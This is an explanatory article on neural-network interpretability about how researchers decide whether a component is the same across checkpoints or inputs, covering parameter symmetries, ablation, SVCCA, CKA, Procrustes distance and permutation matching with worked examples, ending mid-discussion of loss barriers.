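# Identifying the same internal component of a neural network across checkpoints and inputs

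## Why a component's identity is in question

A neural network is a mathematical function with a very large number of adjustable numbers, called weights. Training changes the weights gradually over many thousands of steps, and researchers who study training save copies of them along the way, called checkpoints. Interpretability, the study of what happens inside these networks, mostly works on one checkpoint, usually the last. A researcher looks for the component that performs a particular function, which may be a single neuron, a group of neurons or some larger part. To claim that a component persists through training, or works the same way on different kinds of input, the researcher also has to say what makes the component at one checkpoint or on one input the same as the component at another. Researchers use several criteria for this, and these can give different results for the same network.

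A researcher who finds a component of a language model at one training checkpoint may want to know whether it is still there at a later one. *When Do Attention Circuits Form?* (Xu, 2026) examines this for induction heads in Pythia 1B, a model with about a billion weights for which EleutherAI published 154 checkpoints. An induction head helps the model continue repeated text. If a text contains A followed by B, and later A again, the head looks back to B and makes B more likely as the next word. Xu scored every head by how many times more attention it gives to the correct earlier position than to other positions on average. At step 3,000, two heads had similar scores: L4·H4 (layer 4, head 4) at 172 and L5·H7 at 164. By the end of training, at step 143,000, L4·H4 was at 182, but L5·H7 had fallen to about 50, Xu's threshold for counting a head as an induction head.

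It is unclear whether L5·H7 is still the same component. It is in the same position, and training changed its weights gradually from their earlier values. But a researcher who started with the last checkpoint might never have picked it out. A second model, OLMoE, has a more extreme case, in which head L7·H15 went from 165 times the baseline to 3 times.

### The parts of a network

Most language models are transformers. A transformer turns each token (a word or piece of a word) into a list of numbers, then revises that list in a series of layers. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026), a survey of interpretability, describes this process as a running sum. Each layer reads the sum, called the residual stream, and adds its own output to it.

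Attention heads and MLP (multi-layer perceptron) blocks do the adding. Attention heads move information between positions in the text, and Pythia 1B has 8 of them in each of its 16 layers. An MLP block works on one position at a time. It multiplies the incoming list by a matrix of weights, applies a simple nonlinear function to each resulting number, and multiplies by a second matrix. Each slot in the list between the two matrices is a neuron, and the number in that slot on a given input is the neuron's activation.

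The activations of a layer of D neurons on N inputs form a table with N rows and D columns. *Similarity of Neural Network Models* (Klabunde, Schumacher and colleagues, 2023) bases its survey of ways to compare the insides of networks on this table. Each row holds the whole layer's response to one input, and each column holds one neuron's firing pattern, which is its activations over all the inputs. Two checkpoints give two tables. If the inputs are the same, the rows correspond, but it is hard to tell whether the columns do.

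Individual neurons are often the wrong components to follow, although they are the obvious choice because they are numbered. Many neurons are polysemantic, meaning that they respond strongly to several concepts that look unrelated to a human. A concept may also be spread over many neurons. Researchers therefore look for features, which are properties of the input that the network represents. They usually model a feature as a direction, a fixed set of weights over the neurons of a layer. The feature's strength on an input is the weighted sum of those neurons' activations. If two neurons have activations 4 and 1, the direction (0.6, 0.8) has strength 0.6 × 4 + 0.8 × 1 = 3.2. Several directions together span a subspace.

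A file of weights does not list directions, so some method has to find them, such as a sparse autoencoder, a second model that learns to rewrite activations as a sum of a few features. The direction a method finds may not be the only one. Barez and colleagues give the example of refusal. Researchers have found a direction that pushes a model towards or away from refusing a request, but this does not show that the direction is the model's whole representation of refusal, or that no other structure would have the same effect. So it can be unclear which component is meant even within a single checkpoint.

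### Two neurons by hand

Even where a part has a number, the number means less than it seems to. A network small enough to compute by hand shows this. It has two inputs, x₁ and x₂, and two neurons that use the ReLU function, which keeps positive numbers and turns negative ones into zero. Neuron 1 computes ReLU(x₁ + x₂), neuron 2 computes ReLU(x₁ − 2x₂), and the network outputs 3 times neuron 1's value plus 8 times neuron 2's. On the input (3, 1), the neurons give 4 and 1, so the output is 12 + 8 = 20. On (1, 2), they give 3 and 0, so the output is 9.

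Swapping the neurons, each with its input and output weights, only reorders the terms of the output sum. If we then multiply the input weights of the neuron now in first place by 4 and divide its output weight by 4, it computes ReLU(4x₁ − 8x₂) and its output weight is 2 instead of 8.

| Network | Neuron 1 | Neuron 2 | Output weights | Activations on (3, 1) | Activations on (1, 2) | Outputs |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
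| Original | ReLU(x₁ + x₂) | ReLU(x₁ − 2x₂) | 3, 8 | 4, 1 | 3, 0 | 20, 9 |
| Swapped | ReLU(x₁ − 2x₂) | ReLU(x₁ + x₂) | 8, 3 | 1, 4 | 0, 3 | 20, 9 |
| Swapped and rescaled | ReLU(4x₁ − 8x₂) | ReLU(x₁ + x₂) | 2, 3 | 4, 4 | 0, 3 | 20, 9 |

All three networks compute the same function on every input. On the input (3, 1), neuron 1 has the value 4 in both the first and last rows, so the two neurons match perfectly by index even though they compute different things. The true counterpart of the old neuron 2 has moved to a different index, and its value is now 4 instead of 1.

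Any hidden layer's neurons can be reordered without changing the network's output, and with some activation functions their weights can also be rescaled. *Parameter Symmetries Determine Representational Geometry in Overparameterized Nonlinear Networks* (2026) expresses both changes as formulas for one hidden layer. The output is a sum with one term per neuron, aσ(w·x + b), where w and b are the neuron's input weights and bias, σ is the activation function and a is the output weight. Reordering the neurons only reorders the terms, so the sum stays the same for any activation function. Because ReLU(αz) = α·ReLU(z) for any positive α, replacing w, b and a by αw, αb and a/α also leaves a ReLU neuron's term unchanged. A layer of d ReLU neurons therefore has d! equivalent orderings (about 3.6 million for ten neurons) and one free scale per neuron. *Sharp Covering-Number Bounds for Feedforward ReLU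 Networks via Parameter Symmetries* (2026) points out that rescaling fails for activation functions such as the sigmoid or tanh, where multiplying the input by α does not multiply the output by α. Transformers have additional symmetries.

Even the number of neurons can change without changing the function. *Not all solutions are created equal* (2026) uses two further edits that leave the output unchanged. One copies a neuron and gives each copy half the original output weight. The other inserts a neuron with arbitrary input weights and an output weight of zero. The inserted neuron may have a rich firing pattern, and a researcher could give it a plausible label, although nothing downstream depends on it.

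### Between networks, within a run, across inputs

How much of this trouble arises depends on what one is comparing.

A neuron's index doesn't identify it across two networks that started from different random weights. Neuron 512 in one has no more to do with neuron 512 in the other than with any other neuron in the layer. Klabunde and colleagues note that researchers usually treat the numbering of neurons as arbitrary, so most similarity measures ignore it by design. More generally, they point out that one must first decide which changes to a representation leave it "the same". Reordering the neurons is the mildest such change. Also allowing rotations of the whole space, or any invertible linear map, makes more pairs of representations count as identical. Similar outputs don't show that two networks' representations match, since quite different representations may produce them.

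Identifying a unit is easier within a single training run, because training does not swap neurons between steps. Neuron 512 at step 10,001 is neuron 512 at step 10,000 with slightly different weights. But a shared index guarantees only this continuous history, and what the unit does may change completely. *Which Attention Heads Matter for In-Context Learning?* (Yin and Steinhardt, 2025) studied function-vector heads, whose activations encode which task the examples in a prompt demonstrate. It found that many of these heads began training as induction heads, and found no heads that changed in the opposite direction. *Time Course MechInterp* (2025) reports similar changes in the model OLMo-7B, where inactive heads often take on a specialised role and often become inactive again.

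Features lack even a shared history to link them across checkpoints. Barez and colleagues write that the representations at two checkpoints may use different bases, or sets of directions in which the network lays out its information, so a feature found at one checkpoint has no automatic counterpart at the other. In practice, a sparse autoencoder trained on one checkpoint works less well on another, as does a probe, a simple classifier that reads a property off the activations. Barez and colleagues call this the correspondence problem, and in their view methods for following features through training differ mainly in how they solve it. They add that a capability can remain stable while its implementation changes, so an explanation that holds at one checkpoint may fail at others in the same run.

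Finally, the weights stay the same across inputs. Each neuron is still identifiable, and a direction found on one kind of text can still be used on another. Only the component's activity and function can differ. For example, a polysemantic neuron responds to one concept in one set of documents and to an unrelated concept in another. A researcher may therefore check an explanation only on the kind of data that suggested it. *Position* (2026), a paper that argues for studying how models train, warns that such checks can create an illusion of understanding.

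### Removing and replacing a component

Firing patterns show when a component is active. To find out what depends on it, researchers interfere with it, in one of two ways.

Ablation removes a component's contribution, by setting it to zero or to its average, and measures the damage. Yin and Steinhardt gave 12 language models prompts with ten worked examples of a task and an eleventh item to complete, and replaced the outputs of selected heads with their averages. They preferred the average because zero can put the rest of the network in a state that never occurs in normal use. Removing function-vector heads cut accuracy sharply. Removing induction heads also seemed to do harm, until Yin and Steinhardt kept those that also scored high as function-vector heads. In models above a billion weights, removing the remaining induction heads then did about as little harm as removing heads at random.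 A second test, on ordinary text, measured how much the model's predictions improve between the 50th and the 500th token. In models above 345 million weights, this improvement depended more on induction heads than on function-vector heads, though the gap narrowed as models grew. The heads and their weights were the same in both tests, but the inputs and the measure both changed, so the reversal can't be attributed to either change alone.

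Activation patching replaces a component's activation with one recorded in another run and measures what changes. Yin and Steinhardt used it to find function-vector heads. For a task such as giving the opposite of a word, they recorded each head's average activation over prompts with correct examples. They then shuffled the answers among the examples, so that the prompt no longer demonstrated the task, and ran the model again with one head's activation replaced by its recorded average. The head's score is how much this raises the probability of the correct answer. A high score means that the head's activation carries enough information about the task to partly offset the shuffling.

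Ablation matches neurons in the two-neuron network better than the index did. In the original network, setting neuron 2 to zero on the input (3, 1) lowers the output from 20 to 12. In the swapped and rescaled network, setting neuron 1 to zero also lowers it from 20 to 12, so ablation correctly pairs the two. But if the original neuron 2 is duplicated and the output weight of each copy is halved, ablating one copy lowers the output by only 4, half the original effect, even though the network computes the same function and each copy fires exactly as the original did.

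### What a match consists of

A match is a claim that two components, found at different checkpoints or on different kinds of input, are the same. The literature uses "the same" in five main senses.

1. Same geometry: two layers match if they arrange the same inputs in the same pattern of distances or angles, whatever the individual neurons do.
2. Same unit: two units match if they share an index within one run, or if they line up once someone has reordered one network's units to fit the other's.
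3. Same feature: two features match if they are active on the same inputs, or if they point the same way in a space that both checkpoints share.
4. Same causal effect: two components match if removing or replacing them changes the output in the same way.
5. Same role in a circuit, a circuit being a subset of components and connections that suffices for some behaviour: two components match if they perform the same step of the computation, even where a different head performs it later in training.

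L5·H7 is plainly the same unit at step 3,000 and step 143,000, but whether it has the same function depends on a number that Xu had to choose. Which of the five senses of identity a researcher needs depends on the claim, and every match under any of them has a criterion, a threshold and a noise floor.

Xu classifies a head as an induction head if its attention to the position an induction head should attend to reaches 50 times the baseline. Xu also scored attention to randomly chosen positions, with 500 draws at each of five checkpoints. The 99th percentile of these random scores, which serves as the chance level, stayed between about 1.5 and 2.1 throughout training. L5·H7 finishes with a score of about 50, which is right at the threshold and about 25 times the chance level. At the last checkpoint, 33 of the model's 128 heads exceed the chance level, but the final induction circuit has only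 three heads. Whether a head still counts as an induction head therefore depends mostly on where the threshold is set. The statistic used for the chance level also matters. At step 80,000, the largest random draw scored 768 and the best real head scored 152, so using the maximum instead of the 99th percentile would have left no induction heads.

Besides the chance score, the other baseline is the difference a method reports when nothing in the network has changed. *Representational drift in a code model* (Wilam, 2026) measured this by running two samples of test prompts through the same checkpoint. The two sets of neurons selected overlapped by only 0.84, so with that method, an overlap of 0.8 between two checkpoints would be very little evidence that anything had changed.

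## Comparing whole layers: SVCCA, CKA and Procrustes distance

To find out whether a layer has kept the same geometry, a researcher runs the same inputs through both checkpoints, records each checkpoint's activations in a table, and calculates a single number for how similar the two tables are. The tables, X and Y, have a row for each input and a column for each neuron. The researcher usually centres them first by subtracting each neuron's average from its column.

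The common measures differ mainly in their invariances, which are the changes to a layer that by design don't affect the score. Uniform scaling multiplies all of a layer's activations by one number. A rotation mixes the neurons together but keeps every distance and angle between inputs. In this literature, "rotation" also covers mirror images and reorderings of the neurons. An invertible linear map can also stretch some directions and shrink others, as long as it doesn't flatten any completely.

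### How the measures work

Canonical correlation analysis (CCA) first finds a weighted sum of X's neurons and a weighted sum of Y's neurons whose activations correlate as strongly as possible. Their correlation is ρ₁. It then finds the most correlated pair of weighted sums that are uncorrelated with the first pair, which gives ρ₂, and continues until it has p pairs, where p is the number of neurons in the narrower layer. The usual summary is the mean correlation, (ρ₁ + … + ρₚ)/p.

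Because the search can choose any weights, applying an invertible linear map to either layer leaves the result unchanged. Kornblith, Norouzi and colleagues (2019), in *Similarity of Neural Network Representations Revisited*, give the argument for wanting this invariance. The next layer multiplies the activations by its own weights, and those weights could undo any such map, so the network would work as before. But Kornblith and colleagues also prove that the invariance makes a measure useless for wide layers. If a layer has at least as many neurons as there are inputs, and its activations are varied enough, its neurons can be combined to produce any pattern of activity across those inputs, so all such layers get the same score. They also object that training depends on scale, which such a measure ignores. Gradient descent, the usual training method, learns high-variance directions first in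 simple linear cases, and networks that start from different random weights end up with similar high-variance directions.

In *SVCCA*, Raghu, Gilmer and colleagues (2017) remove each layer's low-variance directions before applying CCA. Their method, singular vector canonical correlation analysis (SVCCA), splits each table into principal components, which are uncorrelated directions ordered by how much of the layer's variance they account for, and keeps the first ones that together account for 99% of it. Raghu and colleagues show why this helps with a 50-dimensional layer A and two 200-dimensional layers, B and C, that both contain A's 50 dimensions. The other 150 dimensions are noise in B and useful information in C. CCA gives the same correlations for A with B as for A with C, but removing the low-variance directions first separates the two cases if the noise is small. Rotating or uniformly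 scaling a layer doesn't change SVCCA's result. Other invertible linear maps leave the result unchanged only if they don't change which directions are kept.

Linear centred kernel alignment (CKA), which Kornblith and colleagues proposed for this purpose, compares pairs of inputs. For each layer, one makes a square table of the dot products between its responses to every two inputs, which shows how alike the layer's responses are. CKA is the cosine of the angle between the two square tables, with each table treated as one long list of numbers. An equivalent formula uses the neurons directly:

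CKA(X, Y) = ‖YᵀX‖² / (‖XᵀX‖ ‖YᵀY‖)

Here ‖M‖ is the square root of the sum of the squared entries of M. The numerator adds up the squared dot products between every neuron of X and every neuron of Y. The score runs from 0 to 1 and doesn't change if either representation is rotated or uniformly scaled, but it can change if one is stretched in particular directions. Kornblith and colleagues show that when CCA is summarised by the mean of the squared correlations, both it and CKA add up the squared overlaps between the principal components of X and those of Y. CCA counts every overlap equally, whereas CKA multiplies each one by the variances of the two components. *Representation Potentials of Foundation Models for Multimodal Alignment* (2025), a survey, calls CKA one of the most widely used measures for comparing representations.

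Orthogonal Procrustes distance measures how far apart the tables remain after rotating one to fit the other as closely as possible. The squared distance is

‖X‖² + ‖Y‖² − 2‖XᵀY‖*

where ‖M‖* is the sum of the singular values of M, the factors by which M stretches space along its principal directions. Ding, Denain and Steinhardt (2021), in *Grounding Representation Similarity with Statistical Testing*, first divide each table by its overall size. The squared distance then ignores uniform scaling as well as rotations, and lies between 0 (identical) and 2.

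### An example with four inputs

Two neurons and four inputs are enough to show how far these measures can disagree. Take three firing patterns:

- a = (1, 1, −1, −1)
- b = (1, −1, 1, −1)
- c = (1, −1, −1, 1)

Suppose the vectors a, b and c each sum to zero, and no two of them are correlated. At the first checkpoint, the two neurons' activations are 10a and b, so X = [10a, b]. At the second checkpoint, the first neuron's activations are unchanged and the second's are c instead of b, so Y = [10a, c].

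The dot product of 10a with itself is 400, and the dot product of b or c with itself is 4. The layers overlap only in 10a, so the numerator of CKA is 400² = 160,000. Each factor in the denominator is √(400² + 4²) = √160,016. CKA is therefore 160,000/160,016, or about 0.9999.

10a accounts for 400/404 (99.01%) of each layer's variance, which is just enough for SVCCA's filter to discard the second neuron. CCA then compares 10a with itself, so the score is 1. Plain CCA keeps both directions and gives correlations of 1 and 0, which average 0.5.

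No weighted sum of 10a and c correlates with b, so no direction in the layer represents b any more. If some behaviour of the network depends on b, the component behind that behaviour is gone. Yet two of the measures give scores that would usually be taken as proof that the layer hasn't changed.

The SVCCA score also depends on whether the 99% threshold applies to the variances or to the singular values, which are square roots of the variances (up to a constant). The main text of Raghu and colleagues' paper applies it to the variances, but the formula in its appendix applies it to the singular values. The singular values of X are 20 and 2, so the first makes up only 91% of their sum. The appendix's rule therefore keeps both neurons, and SVCCA falls from 1 to 0.5.

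The next comparison is between [a, b] and [a, 0.1b], where b is still present but ten times weaker. All the canonical correlations are 1, because the change in strength doesn't affect CCA, but CKA is about 0.71.

| Measure | Ignores | [10a, b] and [10a, c] | [a, b] and [a, 0.1b] |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mean canonical correlation | Any invertible linear map | 0.5 | 1 |
| SVCCA, 99% of variance | Rotations, uniform scaling | 1 | 1 |
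| Linear CKA | Rotations, uniform scaling | 0.9999 | 0.71 |
| Squared Procrustes distance (0 = identical, 2 = maximum) | Rotations, uniform scaling | 0.02 | 0.45 |

CKA therefore falls much further when b survives but weakens than when b disappears, because b started out as strong as a in the first case and far weaker than a in the second. The weakening matters unless the next layer's weight on b has changed to compensate, as in the rescaled two-neuron network.

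Procrustes distance has the same weakness as CKA in a milder form. In the first pair, b accounts for about 1% of the variance, and losing it moves the squared distance about 1% of the way from 0 to 2. CKA effectively squares that share, so it falls by only 0.01%. More generally, Ding and colleagues point out that if two layers differ only in their singular values, squared Procrustes distance adds up the squared differences between those values, whereas CKA depends on products of their squares, so the largest singular values dominate CKA.

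### Early results on training runs and random seeds

One of the first uses of SVCCA was to study how layers change during training. Raghu and colleagues trained two common types of image-recognition network, one convolutional and one residual, on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes. They compared every layer at several points in training with every layer at the end. Layers near the input came close to their final form first, and later layers followed, except for those at the very top.

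A second experiment supports this finding without relying on the similarity score. Raghu and colleagues stopped updating the lower layers early in training, then the higher layers one after another. This saved computation, and accuracy on new images seemed to improve slightly. Accuracy should have fallen if the lower layers had still needed important changes.

They also tested whether the directions that SVCCA finds matter to the network. After comparing two networks trained from different random seeds (different starting weights), they kept only the 25 best-matched directions in a 512-neuron layer of one network. Accuracy stayed almost the same, but it was much lower when they kept the 25 most active neurons instead. This is stronger evidence than a similarity score because it shows that the matched directions are enough for the task. It doesn't show that each direction has the same function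 in both networks.

To test the measures, Kornblith and colleagues (2019) trained ten copies of a ten-layer convolutional network on CIFAR-10 from different seeds. For each layer in one copy, they looked for the most similar layer in another, which should be the layer at the same depth. They found the right layer 99.3% of the time with linear CKA, 1.4% and 10.6% with the two summaries of CCA, and 9.9% and 15.1% with two versions of SVCCA. Without the denominator, which corrects for scale, CKA's accuracy fell to 22.2%.

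This result helped to make CKA popular, but it has limits. When Kornblith and colleagues repeated the test on the twelve sublayers of transformer encoders, which all have the same width, every measure did clearly better than chance, and one version of CCA was among the best. The test also rewards a measure for telling layers apart, which can be done from a few strong directions. Their analysis of two CIFAR-10 networks found that the directions the two networks shared were mostly those with the highest variance. In the second-to-last layer, which has 64 neurons, the shared part had about ten dimensions, one for each class. A measure can therefore match this layer correctly even though most of its directions have no counterpart in the other network.

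The same calculation works on two checkpoints of one network. *Anatomy of Catastrophic Forgetting* (2020), a study of how networks lose earlier skills when they learn new ones, describes CKA as a way to compare one network under different weights. The paper's formula for CKA mistakenly squares both norms in the denominator, so a layer compared with itself would not generally score 1.

### Testing the measures against behaviour

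Ding and colleagues asked whether the measures respond to changes that affect what a network can do and ignore changes that don't. They tested CKA, Procrustes distance and projection-weighted CCA (PWCCA), which gives more weight to directions that account for more of the layer's activity.

One preliminary test compared BERT models (language models from 2018 with twelve layers of 768 neurons) that differed only in their random seed. Measured by PWCCA, layer 7 of one model was further from layer 7 of the other than from any other layer in its own model. CKA could separate the other model's layer 7 from layers 4 and 10 of the same model, and Procrustes distance could separate layers that were four or five apart.

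In another, they deleted a layer's principal components one by one, starting with the weakest, and trained a probe on what was left to tell positive film reviews from negative ones. They counted the deletion as detectable once it produced a larger distance than a change of seed did. In BERT's last layer, PWCCA detected it after about 55% of the components were gone, when the probe's accuracy had fallen from 80% to 75%. Procrustes distance detected it at about 85%, with accuracy at 70%, and CKA only at 97%, with accuracy at 63%, where guessing would give 50%. As in the four-input example, the weak directions in this real model held information that the probe used, and CKA barely changed as they were deleted.

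The main tests make this comparison systematic. For each test, Ding and colleagues collected a set of representations and usually took the one with the highest accuracy as the reference. They measured how far every other representation was from the reference, both in distance and in accuracy, and then calculated the rank correlation between the two lists. A correlation of 1 would mean that the distance puts the representations in exactly the same order as the difference in accuracy. For the language models, they found these correlations:

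| What varied | Accuracy measured | Procrustes | CKA | PWCCA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Seed and layer | Probe for answers to questions | 0.862 | 0.876 | 0.763 |
| Seed and layer | Probe for sentiment | 0.890 | 0.905 | 0.829 |
| Seed and deleted components | Probe for sentiment | 0.860 | 0.751 | 0.870 |
| Fine-tuning seed | Unusual sentence pairs | 0.551 | 0.462 | 0.568 |
| Pretraining and fine-tuning seeds | Sentence pairs with antonyms | 0.243 | 0.227 | 0.204 |
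| Pretraining and fine-tuning seeds | Sentence pairs with numbers | 0.071 | 0.122 | 0.031 |

Procrustes distance is close to the best measure in every row except the last, where all three do badly. CKA is the best at telling layers apart but the worst at detecting deleted components. The deletion test is more relevant for a researcher who wants to know whether something has disappeared from a layer.

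The fourth row comes closest to a comparison between checkpoints, because all 100 models began as the same pretrained BERT and differed only in the random seed of their further training. They performed about equally well on ordinary examples, but their accuracy on unusual ones ranged from 0 to nearly 60%. The distances predicted part of this difference, even though Ding and colleagues calculated them only on ordinary examples. The correlation was about 0.55, which is too low to infer from a small distance that two models behave alike. None of the tests follows a single run from checkpoint to checkpoint, so they give only indirect evidence of how well the measures compare checkpoints.

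### Chance levels and sampling errors

Two layers with nothing in common can still have a high CKA. To estimate how much similarity arises by chance, one can shuffle the rows of one table, so that the first layer's response to one input is paired with the second layer's response to another, and then recompute CKA.

The four-input patterns show how large this can be. If we compare a layer with a copy of itself whose inputs have been shuffled, and average CKA over all possible shuffles, the result is 1/3 for a layer with the single pattern a, 2/3 for [a, b], and 1 for [a, b, c]. In the [a, b, c] layer, every pair of inputs is equally similar, so shuffling the inputs leaves their similarities unchanged and CKA is 1 for every wrong pairing.

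*From Plato to Aristotle* (2026) proves in general that the chance level of CKA grows with a layer's effective dimension, roughly the number of directions over which its variance is spread. This dimension may change during training, so a rise in ordinary CKA could come from a rise in the chance level. A debiased version of CKA has a chance level of zero for every pair of layers.

Studies of whether independently trained networks converge on similar representations often report the highest score among all pairs of layers, which inflates the result. *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (2026) re-examined the claim of convergence and compared published corrections for chance. It found that two earlier corrections for CKA, from 2024 and 2025, neither keep 1 as the maximum score nor account for choosing the best pair. Its own method does both. According to a summary by Umar and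 Laio (2026), in *Signal-to-Noise Ratio and Sample Size Govern Representational Alignment in Neural Networks*, convergence after this correction was clearest when measured by which inputs are each other's nearest neighbours, and weaker in the overall geometry that CKA measures.

*From Plato to Aristotle* disputes part of that conclusion. If the correction subtracts more from layers with a higher effective dimension, it can reverse the order of two pairs of models, so a trend in CKA may vanish because of the correction alone. This can also happen when the researcher chooses the layers in advance, as when following a single layer through training. Debiased CKA avoids the problem because its chance level doesn't vary.

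Using a limited number of inputs causes a further error. *Centered Kernel Distance* (2026) points out that CKA has no unbiased estimator, so no formula applied to a sample of inputs gives the correct value on average. CKA divides by the overall scale of each representation, and that scale also has to be estimated from the sample. Measures that divide by an estimated scale need more inputs to be accurate.

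Recording too few neurons lowers the score instead. *Spectral Analysis of Representational Similarity with Limited Neurons* (Kang, Canatar and Chung, 2025) studies this problem for neuroscience, where researchers can record only a small part of a brain region. With few neurons, the weaker principal components mix with one another and no longer point in their true directions, so their overlap with those of another system shrinks. When Kang and colleagues compared a layer of an image network with small random samples of its own neurons, CKA fell as the samples got smaller. Their proposed correction assumes a particular mathematical form for how fast the variances fall from one component to the next, and it reliably recovers only the strongest components. With an artificial network, it is easier to record every neuron.

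Noise in the training data can make two networks truly less alike, even when the similarity measure is accurate. Umar and Laio trained pairs of networks on separate samples from the same noisy source. They compared them with a measure based on nearest neighbours, because they consider CKA and SVCCA unsuitable for strongly curved representations. Similarity rose as the noise fell, and was lowest when the training set was about the largest that the network could fit perfectly. In their simplest model, with a signal five times as strong as the noise, the calculated correlation between what the two networks learn is 0.83 with twice as many training examples as input dimensions, but 0.33 with 1.1 times as many. Umar and Laio also found networks that performed equally well but differed in how similar they were to one another. A low similarity between two runs may therefore reflect the data more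 than any difference in how the networks solve the task.

Finally, every score depends on the choice of inputs. In the four-input example, b and c are identical on the first two inputs, so a researcher who used only those would see no change. Nanda, Speicher and colleagues (2022), in *Measuring Representational Robustness of Neural Networks Through Shared Invariances*, found a similar effect in image networks. They took two networks that differed only in their seed and had a CKA of 0.967 on ordinary images. For each image, they started from random pixels and constructed a second input that the first network represented in almost the same way. If the networks ignored the same differences between inputs, the second network should also have represented the two versions alike. But the CKA between the second network's responses to the originals and its responses to the constructed versions was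 only about 0.6, and swapping the networks' roles gave a similar result. Another pair of networks, trained to resist small changes to their inputs, had a slightly lower ordinary CKA of 0.937 but scored about 0.94 on this test. Ordinary CKA was therefore misleading about which pair would be more alike on unfamiliar inputs.

### From a layer to its components

A whole-layer score can't identify individual components, however well the inputs are sampled. Suppose a layer starts as [a, b] and rotates by 45 degrees, so that its neurons now fire as (1.41, 0, 0, −1.41) and (0, −1.41, 1.41, 0). Each neuron's firing pattern has changed, and each now responds to only two of the four inputs. But CKA and the mean canonical correlation are both 1, and the Procrustes distance is 0, because all these measures ignore rotations. Ignoring rotations makes sense when comparing two networks trained from different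 seeds, but within one training run it discards the information in the neurons' indices. Tracking individual neurons requires a method that matches them one by one.

Whole-layer scores are more useful for detecting when a layer changes. A researcher can compare successive checkpoints on the same inputs and look more closely wherever the score drops. Procrustes distance is a reasonable choice for this, given its results in Ding and colleagues' tests. The researcher has to estimate the noise floor from how much the score between two checkpoints varies across samples of inputs, because comparing a checkpoint with itself on the same inputs always gives a perfect score. A drop larger than this variation shows that the layer's geometry has changed, but not which component is responsible. If the score doesn't drop, that is weak evidence that any particular component survived, especially if the component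 accounts for little of the variance.

One can also compare only the part of a layer that matters for the claim. Raghu and colleagues did something like this when they measured how strongly each layer of an image network correlated with the network's final score for a single class. The correlation with "fire truck" rose at an earlier layer than the correlations with several dog breeds, and similar breeds had similar curves.

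Linear regression does the same for a chosen direction. It finds the weighted sum of the second checkpoint's neurons that best fits the direction's firing pattern at the first checkpoint. In the four-input example, regression explains none of the variance of b when the second layer is [10a, c] and all of it when the second layer is [a, 0.1b], which is correct in both cases. If regression were used to predict the whole of [10a, b] at once from [10a, c], it would explain 99% of the variance, and the loss of b would again be hidden.

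The fit needs testing on new inputs, because a layer with as many neurons as inputs can usually fit any pattern perfectly. The researcher also needs another method, such as a probe or an ablation, to choose the direction. A good fit shows only that the second checkpoint still contains the information. Experiments that insert one checkpoint's activations into another, such as model stitching, can test whether the rest of the network uses that information in the same way.

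## Matching units by permutation

Permutation alignment gives every unit in one network exactly one partner in another. The researcher starts with a table of similarities, in which the entry in row i and column j might be the correlation between the firing patterns of network A's unit i and network B's unit j. Giving each unit its own partner amounts to reordering B's units. The assignment problem is to find the reordering with the highest total similarity. For two layers of three units, the table might look like this:

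| | B1 | B2 | B3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| A1 | 0.9 | 0.8 | 0.1 |
| A2 | 0.8 | 0.1 | 0.0 |
| A3 | 0.1 | 0.2 | 0.7 |

A greedy method takes the largest entry, crosses out its row and column, and repeats. It pairs A1 with B1 (0.9) and A3 with B3 (0.7), which leaves A2 with B2 (0.1), for a total of 1.7. B1 is the only good match for A2, so the best reordering pairs those two (0.8), A1 with B2 (0.8) and A3 with B3 (0.7), for a total of 2.3.

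*Git Re-Basin* (Ainsworth, Hayase and Srinivasa, 2022) counts about 10³⁴⁹⁸ possible reorderings for a network with three layers of 512 units, far too many to try. The Hungarian algorithm finds the best reordering of a single layer much faster, in time that grows roughly with the cube of the number of units. It assigns a number to each row and column of the table so that no entry exceeds the sum of its row's and column's numbers. In the example, 0.8, 0.7 and 0.7 work for the rows, with 0.1, 0 and 0 for the columns. A reordering uses each row and column once, so its total can't exceed the sum of all six numbers, 2.3. The algorithm adjusts the numbers until some reordering's total equals their sum, so no other reordering can have a higher total. Researchers also use the algorithm to pair features from separately trained sparse autoencoders.

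Even the best reordering can mislead about a single unit, because each pairing depends on the whole table. Suppose A2 changes and its row becomes (0, 0.1, 0). The best reordering now pairs A1 with B1 instead of B2, although neither A1 nor B1 has changed. It pairs A2 with B2, at a similarity of only 0.1, because every unit must have a partner. Before treating a pair as a match, the researcher therefore also has to check that its similarity is well above chance. The researcher can also test how much the best total depends on a pairing by forbidding it and solving again. In the original table, forbidding A1 with B2 lowers the best total from 2.3 to 1.7.

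### Comparing activations or weights

Activation matching runs the same inputs through both networks and fills the table with the dot product of the firing patterns for each pair of units, one from each network. Ainsworth and colleagues found that correlations worked equally well. Reordering one layer doesn't affect the firing patterns in another, so each layer is a separate assignment problem.

Weight matching needs no inputs. Two units in the first layer with the same input weights and bias compute the same thing, so their weights can be compared directly. Deeper in the network, a unit has one input weight for each unit in the layer below, so comparing two units' input weights makes sense only once the layer below is in the right order. The same goes for output weights and the layer above. Ainsworth and colleagues prove that with two or more hidden layers, finding the best order for all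 of them at once is NP-hard, which means that no known algorithm can do it efficiently in every case. Their procedure approximates the answer one layer at a time:

1. Start with B's units in their original order.
2. Pick a layer and hold the order of all the others fixed.
3. For each pair of units in that layer, add the dot product of their input weights to the dot product of their output weights.
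4. Solve the assignment problem for this table and reorder the layer.
5. Go through the layers in random order, again and again, until nothing changes.

This usually takes a few seconds to a few minutes, but the procedure may stop at an order that isn't the best overall.

The two-neuron network from the start illustrates step 3. Its neurons have input weights (1, 1) and (1, −2) and output weights 3 and 8, and the swapped copy lists the same neurons in the opposite order. Pairing the neurons by index gives −1 + 24 = 23 for each pair, or 46 in total. Pairing each neuron with its true counterpart gives 2 + 9 = 11 and 5 + 64 = 69, or 80 in total. Weight matching chooses the pairing with the higher total, so it undoes the swap.

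Ainsworth and colleagues also tried a third and much slower method, which learns the order by training. It looks for the reordering that gives the lowest loss when the two networks' weights are averaged. (The loss is the quantity that training minimises.)

### Averaging two networks as a test

For two networks trained from different seeds, nobody knows the correct pairing. Researchers therefore test a reordering indirectly, by mixing the weights of the two networks. If Θ_A is the list of A's weights and Θ_B the list of B's weights after reordering, the mixture is (1 − λ)Θ_A + λΘ_B, where λ runs from 0 (all A) to 1 (all B). The loss barrier is the largest amount by which the mixture's loss, L, exceeds the corresponding mixture of the two losses:

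barrier = max over λ of { L((1 − λ)Θ_A + λΘ_B) − [(1 − λ)L(Θ_A) + λL(Θ_B)] }

The error barrier uses the percentage of inputs that a network gets wrong in place of the loss. Two networks are linearly mode connected if the barrier is about zero.

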